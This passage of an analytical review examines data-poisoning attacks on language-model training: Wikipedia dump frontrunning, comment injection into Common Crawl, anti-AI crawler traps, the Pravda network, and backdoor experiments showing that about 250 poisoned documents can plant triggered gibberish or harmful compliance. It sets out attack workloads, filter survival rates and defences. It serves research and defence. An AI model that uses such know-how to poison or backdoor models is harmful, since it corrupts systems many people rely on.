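The notation is slightly simplified. D is the set of articles, and rᵢ(a) is the probability that someone reverts the edit to article i before the dump records it. The factor bᵢ(a) is 1 if the edit comes before the dump reaches the article and 0 if it comes after.

Because the exact time is unknown, the calculation assumes the worst for the attacker in both factors. Suppose the dump reached an article between 2:00 and 2:50 p.m. An edit at 1:50 was certainly in time, but it counts as a success only if it would have lasted until 2:50, an hour later. About 32% of the reverted edits lasted that long, so this article would add 0.32 to the sum. An edit at 2:10 adds nothing, although it may well have been early enough.

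With the best value of a, the average over all articles was 6.5%, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a conservative estimate of the share of English Wikipedia's articles they could have poisoned if nothing else had stopped them. They based the estimate entirely on public records of other people's edits and made none themselves, because they thought it would be unethical to test the attack on a community of volunteers.

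Some of the paper's assumptions still favour the attacker. It picks the best value of a with hindsight, which it acknowledges is a small cheat, and it ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive IP addresses. But it allows only one attempt per article, while a real attacker could restore a reverted edit.

The 6.5% also looks low beside the paper's own data on reverts. About 10% of reverts took more than a day, so if an attacker had made every edit a day early, around 10% of the edits should still have been in place when the dump arrived, and hardly any would have been late. Carlini and colleagues don't explain why their best result falls below this, though they may have tried only small values of a. The 6.5% is probably too low as a success rate for a single edit of the kind they measured, but it is surely far too high as the share of Wikipedia that anyone could poison,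 because that would require an attempt on every article.

### Smaller Wikipedias

The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%. The attack did better in 22 of them than in English. Carlini and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so there is less room for error, and it changes less from one dump to the next, so the copying speed is steadier. Some larger editions, such as the Spanish and Italian ones, were close to English.

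The estimates at the low end of the range may be low because people rarely edit those Wikipedias, not because they are safer. Infrequent edits make the time of the dump harder to determine from the records, and the worst-case assumptions then lower the estimate. Carlini and colleagues think this explains the very low figures for Slovak and Slovenian. The counts of reverts are also rougher than in English, because none of the researchers actively contributed to any Wikipedia and they had to infer from samples which words each community uses for them. They couldn't obtain the German, Chinese and Czech dumps for the period.

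Developers often have little other text in these languages, so Wikipedia makes up a larger share of their training data. Multilingual BERT, for instance, was trained only on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### What 6.5% of Wikipedia amounts to

Carlini and colleagues call their 6.5% orders of magnitude higher than the poisoning rates that earlier attacks needed. The 6.5% is a success rate per article, and the resulting poisoning rate depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. The comparison therefore works only if the training data is mostly Wikipedia.

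In Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the Olmo 3 models, Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. They use this figure to argue that studies of Wikipedia cover a very small part of what modern models read. If an attacker tried every article and 6.5% of the edits got through, the poisoned share of Dolma 3 would be

0.065 × 0.067% ≈ 0.0044% of documents

or about one document in 23,000. The table repeats the calculation for other training sets. Carlini and colleagues give the shares for WikiText, BERT and the Pile (an older general corpus), and Clayoquot and Bayer give the one for the Common Pile.

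| Training data | Share from Wikipedia | 6.5% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | All of it | 6.5% |
| BERT | Over 75% of words | About 4.9% |
| Common Pile, as used in training | 8.6% of tokens (eight Wikimedia projects) | 0.56% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.067% of documents | 0.0044% |

The rows use different units. Those measured in words or tokens are upper limits, because they count all the text in a poisoned article as poisoned.

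The Common Pile row also shows that a source's size on disk can understate its influence. Wikimedia text makes up only 3.1% of the filtered data by size, but the developers judged it to be high quality and repeated it six times in training, which raised its share to 8.6%. A poisoned article would be repeated too. The developers also didn't filter the Wikimedia text for toxicity, although they did filter some other sources, including wikis that Wikimedia doesn't run.

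English Wikipedia had roughly 6.5 million articles in 2022, so poisoning 6.5% of them would yield more than 400,000 poisoned documents, compared with the 250 that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoors. But the number of edits a realistic attacker can make is a much tighter limit than the number of articles. To get 250 edits into one dump at a 6.5% success rate, they would have to attempt about 3,850, or one every 22 seconds over the day the dump takes, while avoiding rate limits and bans. In the most exposed language they would need about 990 attempts, which a small community would probably still notice. Frontrunning seems better suited to an attacker who wants to change what a model learns from a handful of articles on one subject, and who can keep trying on those.

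### Random order and a review delay

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. One is to record articles in random order, so that nobody can tell when a given article's turn will come. A malicious edit then has to survive until the dump happens to reach it. With an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism and a dump spread evenly over 24 hours, they calculate the protected share of articles as

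1 − Δ / (length of the dump) = 1 − 2.5/24

which they give as 89.5%. This assumes that the attacker doesn't put the edit back from another account after the first revert.

Even under that assumption, 89.5% is close to the highest possible figure. In the same data, about 10% of reverted edits last more than a day. If the attacker makes such an edit when the dump starts, it will still be there when the dump reaches the article. The calculation therefore counts almost none of the edits that last several hours as getting through, though some of them would. The 2.5-hour average is doubtful for the same reason, since reverts that take over a day would by themselves add at least 2.4 hours to it.

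The other proposal is for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot for a day or so before publishing it, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. If anyone could make these corrections, an attacker could use the waiting period to remove good text. Going from a five-minute window to a full day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism. Random ordering only makes the attack harder to time, while a delay lets editors repair the copy. Carlini and colleagues consider the delay the more comprehensive defence.

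Random ordering and a day's delay both depend on someone recognising the edit as bad. An attacker can choose articles that few people watch, or a language with few moderators. The attacker can also write something that a human reader would accept, and then neither defence helps.

### Wikimedia's dumps in 2026

Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability when Carlini and colleagues reported it, but it doesn't appear to have adopted either defence. It has since rebuilt much of its dump system for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the developers' public task tracker, records a January 12, 2026 decision to publish files from a new system and phase out some of the old ones. The stated reason is that the new files are more stable. Another entry, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka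 dump) of MW Content in XML*, lists guaranteeing service levels and switching off the old export as the aims. Neither entry mentions poisoning, random ordering or a review period. One of the project's subtasks is hidden from the public, so Wikimedia could have added a security measure without announcing it.

The most visible change is that dumps now come out only on the 1st of the month and no longer on the 20th, according to a developer's reply to The Anome's *SQL metadata files problem*, a bug report from the operator of a Wikipedia bot. An attacker has half as many chances per year, but an edit captured in a dump now stays in the latest dump for a whole month.

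The new system exports from an internal table that holds the current version of every page and that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The old system worked through the live articles, so the timing errors measured in 2022 don't carry over to the new files. The new files aren't necessarily safer, because a daily update on a fixed schedule could be at least as easy to predict as the old process, though nobody seems to have measured this.

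Wikimedia checks the data behind the new exports for revisions that are missing or don't match the main database, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. A vandalised revision that the system copied correctly would pass this check. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* says the new files also come with SHA-256 hashes. These don't protect against frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the file when Wikimedia computes them.

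The old system also still exists. Wikimedia describes the old XML dumps as deprecated on its downloads page and recommends the new exports. But in the discussion of the January decision, a developer said there was no plan to remove the old file containing the current text of articles, which is probably the one most useful for training. Unless Wikimedia has changed the order in which it copies articles, that file is presumably about as exposed as it was in 2022.

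Developers who wanted rendered pages instead of source text used to be able to download HTML dumps, which Wikimedia published on the 2nd and 21st of each month. In March 2025, Wikimedia moved these dumps to Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial service (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025). Customers can download them in bulk on a schedule they control, and a free account includes one fresh snapshot a month. If each snapshot reflects the moment of the request, different developers get copies from different times, and an attacker has no single public date to target.

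Some of Enterprise's data also comes with a RevertRisk score, which estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted. Clayoquot and Bayer mention this score among the data that the French startup PleIAs has used. A developer could leave out high-risk revisions, or could wait a day and check the public edit history for reverts before training on a dump, which would give much of the benefit of a review delay.

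## Publishing on the open web and surviving data curation

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, while Wikipedia supplies well under 1%. An attacker who wants to get text into the Common Crawl part can only put it on a web page and hope that a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. There is no published list of addresses to buy from and no dump to time an edit against. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this approach would work.

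### Three conditions for getting in

The chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training data is its inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues split it into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". A page is injectable if the attacker can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after a crawler fetches the page and an extraction program reduces it to plain text, removing menus and other clutter. The text is not filtered if the page then passes the developer's checks on language, quality and duplication.

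The attacker has little direct control over any of the three factors. Because the formula multiplies them, a very low value for any one makes a channel useless, however easy the other steps are.

### Comments under other people's pages

Graf and colleagues applied the formula to public comment sections. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran those copies through the extraction program and filters that produced Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming the sites or their users.

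The table shows what would happen to a million crawled pages if an attacker tried to poison all of them. The page counts come from multiplying the paper's rates and are rounded.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
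| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which the figures for the separate stages don't reproduce.)

The filters remove most of the pages for reasons other than the poison. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages, a drop of about a quarter, though Graf and colleagues don't consider it significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a few dozen words at the bottom of someone else's article make little difference to the score. This may also be why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback.

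Graf and colleagues' figure of 0.13% of Common Crawl is more useful as the chance of success on one randomly chosen page than as a comparison with Wikipedia. They point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3 (0.067%), but this is a bit misleading because an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach 0.13%. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that a Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion items. If 3.4% of them have comments, the attacker would need to post about 68 million comments. The percentages also have different denominators, since 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of finished documents.

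### From a probability to a workload

An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the final data and has an inclusion probability of p must try about n/p pages. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in their backdoors, that is

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

With the introduction's inclusion probability of 0.15%, an attacker would need about 167,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower probability than they measured and give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

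The figure of 190,000 both overstates and understates the difficulty. It overstates it by including the 96.6% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who skips those pages has about a 4% chance of success per page (0.719 × 0.055) and needs about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents.

This is harder than it looks because a page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) let people post without an account. If the same share applies to the 3.4%, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker has to look through roughly 820,000 pages to find enough open ones. The attacker still needs to get 6,300 comments published.

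Even an open form may have a spam filter or a moderator behind it. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see such protections in the stored pages and may have overestimated how many pages are injectable. They tested posting on local copies of WordPress, the most common system, but with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. If spam protection on real sites stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to submit about 63,000. Nobody has measured what share of comments real sites block, and it could easily matter more than any factor in the formula.

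The estimate also leaves out the time between posting and crawling. Common Crawl had already fetched every page in the sample. A real comment has to stay up until the crawler comes back, which may not happen before the developer collects the data.

The other rates come from a single pipeline, and a different extraction program or stricter filters would change them. Removing all comments before filtering would reduce the probability to almost nothing, but it would also remove genuine discussion. Graf and colleagues suggest this as a defence, along with treating pages that accept anonymous posts as less trustworthy.

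It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 whole documents, each with more than thirty times as much text. Graf and colleagues found that models trained on comment-style poison moved towards the attacker's preferred brand, but they chose the amount of poison themselves instead of basing it on the 0.13%.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 250 to 300 poisoned pages for each of four attacks. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, while a trigger for a jailbreak (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) survived in only 6.7% and gibberish responses in 1.2%. If a developer used only rewritten text, an attacker would need about 80 times as many comments for an attack that relies on gibberish, but only about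 one and a half times as many to spread an opinion.

### Why adverts fail

Automated advertising does not appear to be a better channel, even though anyone can buy space through an advertising exchange, which puts the advert on many websites without asking each owner to approve it. Graf and colleagues found no text written by an advertiser in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

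A web page normally arrives without its adverts. The reader's browser then runs a script that auctions the space and loads the winning advert. Common Crawl stores the page as the server sends it and doesn't run scripts, so the auction never takes place.

Some other crawlers do run scripts. When Graf and colleagues fetched 10,000 of the pages again with one of them, most of the ad slots filled. But 76% of the ad units were in frames that browsers isolate from the rest of the page for security, so their contents didn't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% did add text to the page, but none of it came from advertisers. About two-thirds was Google's own list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

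Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and adverts that a site sells directly, because the site's owner keeps control over them. Paid text can enter a crawl when it is part of the page itself. DFRLab examined websites belonging to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most of the articles load through scripts, and the copies DFRLab checked in Common Crawl did not contain the article text. Paid press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and Common Crawl stored them in full. Llama 3.1, a large open model from Meta, could reproduce one of these releases almost word for word when given its opening. The model may have learned the text from another website, since companies send press releases to many outlets.

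### Traps already aimed at crawlers

Some people already publish bad pages for AI crawlers to find. Most of them object to companies taking their work for training, and want to waste the crawlers' time or spoil the data rather than plant a particular behaviour in a model.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* followed the output of several such tools, including the Nepenthes maze and a similar trap called Iocaine. Another, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it.

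The researchers found eight public addresses that Reddit users had described as serving this kind of material, then downloaded every copy of their pages from the six Common Crawl releases of January to June 2026. Three of the addresses had been captured with generated content:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made maze | 179 | 55 |
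| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The other five contributed nothing. One site blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text through scripts, one returned only a "too many requests" error, and one served normal blog pages. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, which was the only independent Poison Fountain deployment of the five. All three successful addresses belonged to the tools' own developers, so the study has no example of an ordinary website owner getting this material into the archive.

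The total of 564 also leaves out two websites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct generated documents from those two sites.

A page can be in the archive without ending up in a training set. The only confirmed case of a page reaching a training set is a single Nepenthes page in FineWeb. The researchers searched two of the crawls that went into FineWeb, which together had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, which would predict about one page out of 36. This match suggests the reconstruction is accurate, although one page is very little evidence.

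### What the filters check

Poison Fountain's code survived filtering much better than the mazes did. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. About two-thirds of those contained at least one defect, such as broken logic or a false statement. The researchers then ran all the code through the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of open code models. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub.

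The filters hardly changed the share of bad code either. Hand checks found defects in 66.5% of the code samples before filtering and in 65.2% of those that survived. Poison Fountain's output has the form of usable source code, and the StarCoder2 filters check for that form but not whether the program works.

This result describes the filters and doesn't show that an attack succeeded. StarCoder2's training data comes from public code repositories, not web crawls, so the 93.6% assumes that someone has already uploaded the code to a public repository. At least one existing tool automates such uploads, but the researchers didn't measure how much of its output developers collect. They also didn't train a model on any Poison Fountain or maze output, so the study doesn't show whether this output would make a model worse.

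The results for text were much lower and varied greatly between sets of filters. The researchers used reconstructions of the filters behind the public datasets C4, FineWeb and DCLM.

| Text | Kept by C4 | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
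| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters removed nearly all of the real documentation and 98.8% of a sample of text from FineWeb, which had already passed another developer's filters. Their removal of Poison Fountain's text therefore doesn't show that they detected its errors. Nepenthes produces sentences that don't make sense together, yet its text passed DCLM's filters more often than any of the genuine text did.

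The unfiltered crawl pages are an imperfect comparison because only 28.1% were in English, and the filters are designed to keep English. The documentation is a better comparison for Poison Fountain, whose text mostly imitates technical manuals. C4 kept about half of each. A single rule about the form of the words caused most of the Poison Fountain removals, and it removed real documentation even more often.

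Filters trained to recognize good text had the same weakness. When tested separately from the rest of the pipeline, DCLM's quality classifier kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Some developers use classifiers of this type to select educational material, which a confident explanation of something false can resemble.

The researchers also tested data from three published attacks already shown to affect models. The poisoned versions survived at nearly the same rates as the clean originals, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points. Text filters therefore reduce an attacker's yield mainly by discarding most of the web, poisoned or not. An attacker who can publish more pages can partly make up for that.

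### The Pravda network

An attacker with their own website doesn't need anyone's permission to post, so P(injectable) is 1. But a developer can identify the site and block all of it at once.

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, that republish material from state media and pro-Kremlin figures in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the intended audience is AI systems, and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

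NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in a way meant to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers and debunked them in 48%. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a general warning to be cautious. In 56 answers, the chatbots linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

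NewsGuard's report describes the cause in two different ways. It says the network is infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning pages they find by searching the web while answering, but elsewhere it warns about disinformation saturating their training data. In NIST's terms, the first attack is resource control and only the second is data poisoning. A search provider can remove a bad site from its results immediately, while removing what a model has learned may require retraining it.

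### Search results or training data

The main reply came from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Nearly all the links came in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites covered. They argue that the chatbots had encountered "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little from reliable sources. If grooming had worked, they reason, the chatbots would have referred to the network in answers to all kinds of questions.

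Thirteen questions are too few to establish how often chatbots repeat Russian claims, and the 5% can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33% because the questions and scoring were different. The links are also weak evidence about training, because a chatbot links to pages it found in a search and could repeat a claim it learned in training without any link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used Pravda links as support. The other 17 might reflect training, other websites or the wording of the question.

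The dates are more convincing. In NewsGuard's audit, published on March 6, 2025, one chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump and cited a Pravda article from February 20. Two weeks is far too short a time to crawl an article, train a new model on it and release that model. DFRLab also found that Common Crawl contained only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024. Companies have their own crawlers and the network has other domains, but 37 articles seem unlikely to account for NewsGuard's results.

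Later research also points to search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream media had barely covered. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the relevant answers, though Claude more often added a warning. Some of the claims were only weeks old, such as a July 2026 report that Russia had captured a village.

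Search is therefore almost certainly the main explanation for the chatbots' answers about recent events, which makes the chatbot audits poor evidence for data poisoning. A better test would put the same questions to the same model with its search switched off, using claims old enough to have been in its training data. The network could still be harmful and its effect deliberate, although the title of Alyukov and colleagues' paper seems to suggest otherwise by contrasting information gaps with manipulation. Someone can deliberately publish pages to fill a gap that reliable outlets have left, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create such gaps on purpose.

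### How much of it could reach a model

Common Crawl has taken in many more Pravda pages since those first audits. DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 in English by November 2025, about a thousand times as many as a year earlier. Training data drawn from more recent crawls could contain a good deal of this material.

The number of Pravda pages that survive filtering is unknown. FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of the pages in the unfiltered sample from *Anti-AI in the Wild*. English pages made up 28.1% of that sample, which implies that about 31% of them survived. At that rate, about 12,000 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would remain. The true number could be much lower, because the network copies its articles from elsewhere and developers remove duplicates.

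The network's pages are easy to miscount in a curated dataset. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* searches for "Pravda" domains, but the search goes back to 2013, long before the network began, and more than a third of the matches are in Slovak or Czech. Many of the matches are probably unrelated, because "pravda" means "truth" in several languages and is a common newspaper name. By Brandizzi's own analysis, only 2.68% of the documents were clear propaganda.

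DFRLab writes that Russian and Chinese material has already compromised training data, and expects the Pravda pages to skew future models. It couldn't test the second claim because the Llama model it used had training data only up to December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the opening of older articles and checked whether the model could continue them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had stored at least 17 times in 2023. It couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of an influence operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

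DFRLab takes this as a sign that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. That is true, but the test can't show whether Meta trained on the Doppelgänger pages. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, usually text that appears in it many times, so Meta may have trained on the pages even if the model can't reproduce them.

Training data contains far more openly published state media than Pravda network content. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, all of which had passed its filters. This count covers crawls from 2013 to 2025 and includes some pages several times, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Even if half are repeats, the remaining pages outnumber all the English Pravda pages in the unfiltered archive by about 100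 to 1.

State media from all countries is still a small share of English web text, at 0.19% of FineWeb's pages in 2025. The share is far larger in some other languages, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%), though part of this comes from editorially independent broadcasters. The balance can also shift without any government publishing more. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from about 60% to 93% between 2024 and mid-2025, which Li and colleagues found was mainly because independent outlets had begun to block crawlers.

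There is some evidence that such text can influence a model through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained an existing model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. These documents were concentrated at the end of training and might have much less effect if scattered through trillions of tokens.

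Whether any of this counts as poisoning depends on the aim. A state broadcaster that publishes under its own name for human readers isn't tampering with training data, even if it affects a model. Some Russian operators, however, do appear to be targeting AI systems. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Bloomberg investigation, describes a Russian contractor's leaked plans to influence search engines and chatbots through its own websites. One plan for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages. The contractor also built at least three imitation Wikipedias for Armenia, but the hosting company shut them down.

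Developers have a fairly simple defence against the Pravda network itself, which is to exclude its known domains from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) does this for a multilingual model, and also excludes other sites under EU sanctions. NewsGuard objects that the network keeps adding domains, and that the same claims remain available from the state media it copies. New domains are easier to manage in training data than in live search, because a blocklist has to be up to date only when the developer builds the dataset. The copied claims are a harder problem, because removing them entirely would mean excluding millions of pages from outlets that also publish a lot of ordinary news.

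## How much poison a model needs

An outsider who posts comments or runs websites could plausibly get thousands of poisoned documents into a training set, but not the 10–30% of the data that many image studies assumed. The danger depends on how much poison a model needs and whether that amount grows with the training set. If a model needs a fixed share ε of N examples, the attacker must supply εN, so a dataset ten times the size requires ten times as much poison. If it needs a fixed number k of poisoned examples, a larger dataset makes the attack no harder, and probably easier, because a developer who collects more pages is more likely to include the attacker's.

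### Budgets stated as a percentage

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned language models during pretraining and tested which effects survived post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and let the attacker write 0.1% of the tokens. The attacker knew nothing about the architecture or the post-training. They then post-trained each model on unpoisoned data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example conversations, and then with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

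| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring one product or a false claim in a comparison | No | Survived |

Safety training overwrote the models' compliance with harmful requests, although the trigger still often made the models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained for only 5% of a normal run, weren't capable enough to learn the behaviour.

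They then lowered the rate for the gibberish attack, their most effective. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training, but 0.0001% did not. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% is one million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. Because the total never varied, the results can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens made the difference.

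Which one it was matters a great deal for a large developer. The table shows the attacker's workload for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the size of Olmo 3's.

| Amount of poison | Poisoned tokens | As documents of 1,680 tokens | As comments of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | 15 billion | 8.9 million | 300 million |
| 0.001% of tokens | 150 million | 89,000 | 3 million |
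| A fixed 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 | 8,400 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.1% of training data is practical, because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their corpus, for a total of about 0.27%. That total depends on the corpus, and in Dolma 3 the same attack would reach only about 0.004% of documents. Poisoned comments wouldn't reach 0.1% either. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, commenting on all 2 billion pages in a Common Crawl release would yield about 2.6 million poisoned pages, or 130 million tokens. If poisoning a model required 0.1% of its training data, outsiders would have little chance of poisoning the largest models.

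### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues varied model size and the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter. This is the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, repeating each run three times, for 72 models in all.

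The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It counted as a success if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is high when tokens are hard to predict, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, a share 22 times smaller than for the smallest standard model, yet the attack was no weaker.

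If anything, the smallest model was the most resistant. A chart from Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers worked, shows that 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 such documents, while the smallest needed 150 to 250. "Near-constant" is a fair description, but larger models seem to need slightly fewer documents.

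In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean data increased together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, while extra clean data might dilute the poison, so the near-constant count of poisoned documents could come from these two effects cancelling out. The runs with half and double the data are a better test of dilution because they change only the amount of clean data. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all of them, which is good evidence that dilution matters little over a fourfold range of clean data.

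Developers now train well beyond that range. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would be Chinchilla-optimal for a model of about 300 billion parameters, much larger than any Olmo 3 model. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times the largest one in this study. The trend may well continue at that scale, but nobody has published a pretraining test of it.

Zhang's results are compatible with a constant count of poisoned documents. In their experiments, the amount of poison needed to make a model produce gibberish was between 100,000 and one million tokens. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 250, or about 420,000. The comparison is loose because the two teams formatted the poison differently and Zhang's team measured success after post-training.

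### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training with poisoned text that made this switch. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% of examples, the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

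It also made no difference whether the poisoning started a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway or almost at the end, as long as the learning rate (the size of each training step) stayed the same. Four batches made up entirely of poison were enough each time, but they hold about 4,100 examples, sixteen times as many as 250. Part of the reason may be that models needed more examples when each batch contained a lot of poison, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. Poison placed at random on the web would be spread more thinly across batches.

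Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed barely changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got a similar result for language switching in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

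They summarised the GPT-3.5 results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a fixed success rate, β grows extremely slowly, with log log n. By this formula, an attacker who wants to keep an 80% success rate while the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples needs only about a sixth more poison. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data, so extrapolating from this one is risky. The learning rate had a much larger effect. When they reduced it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

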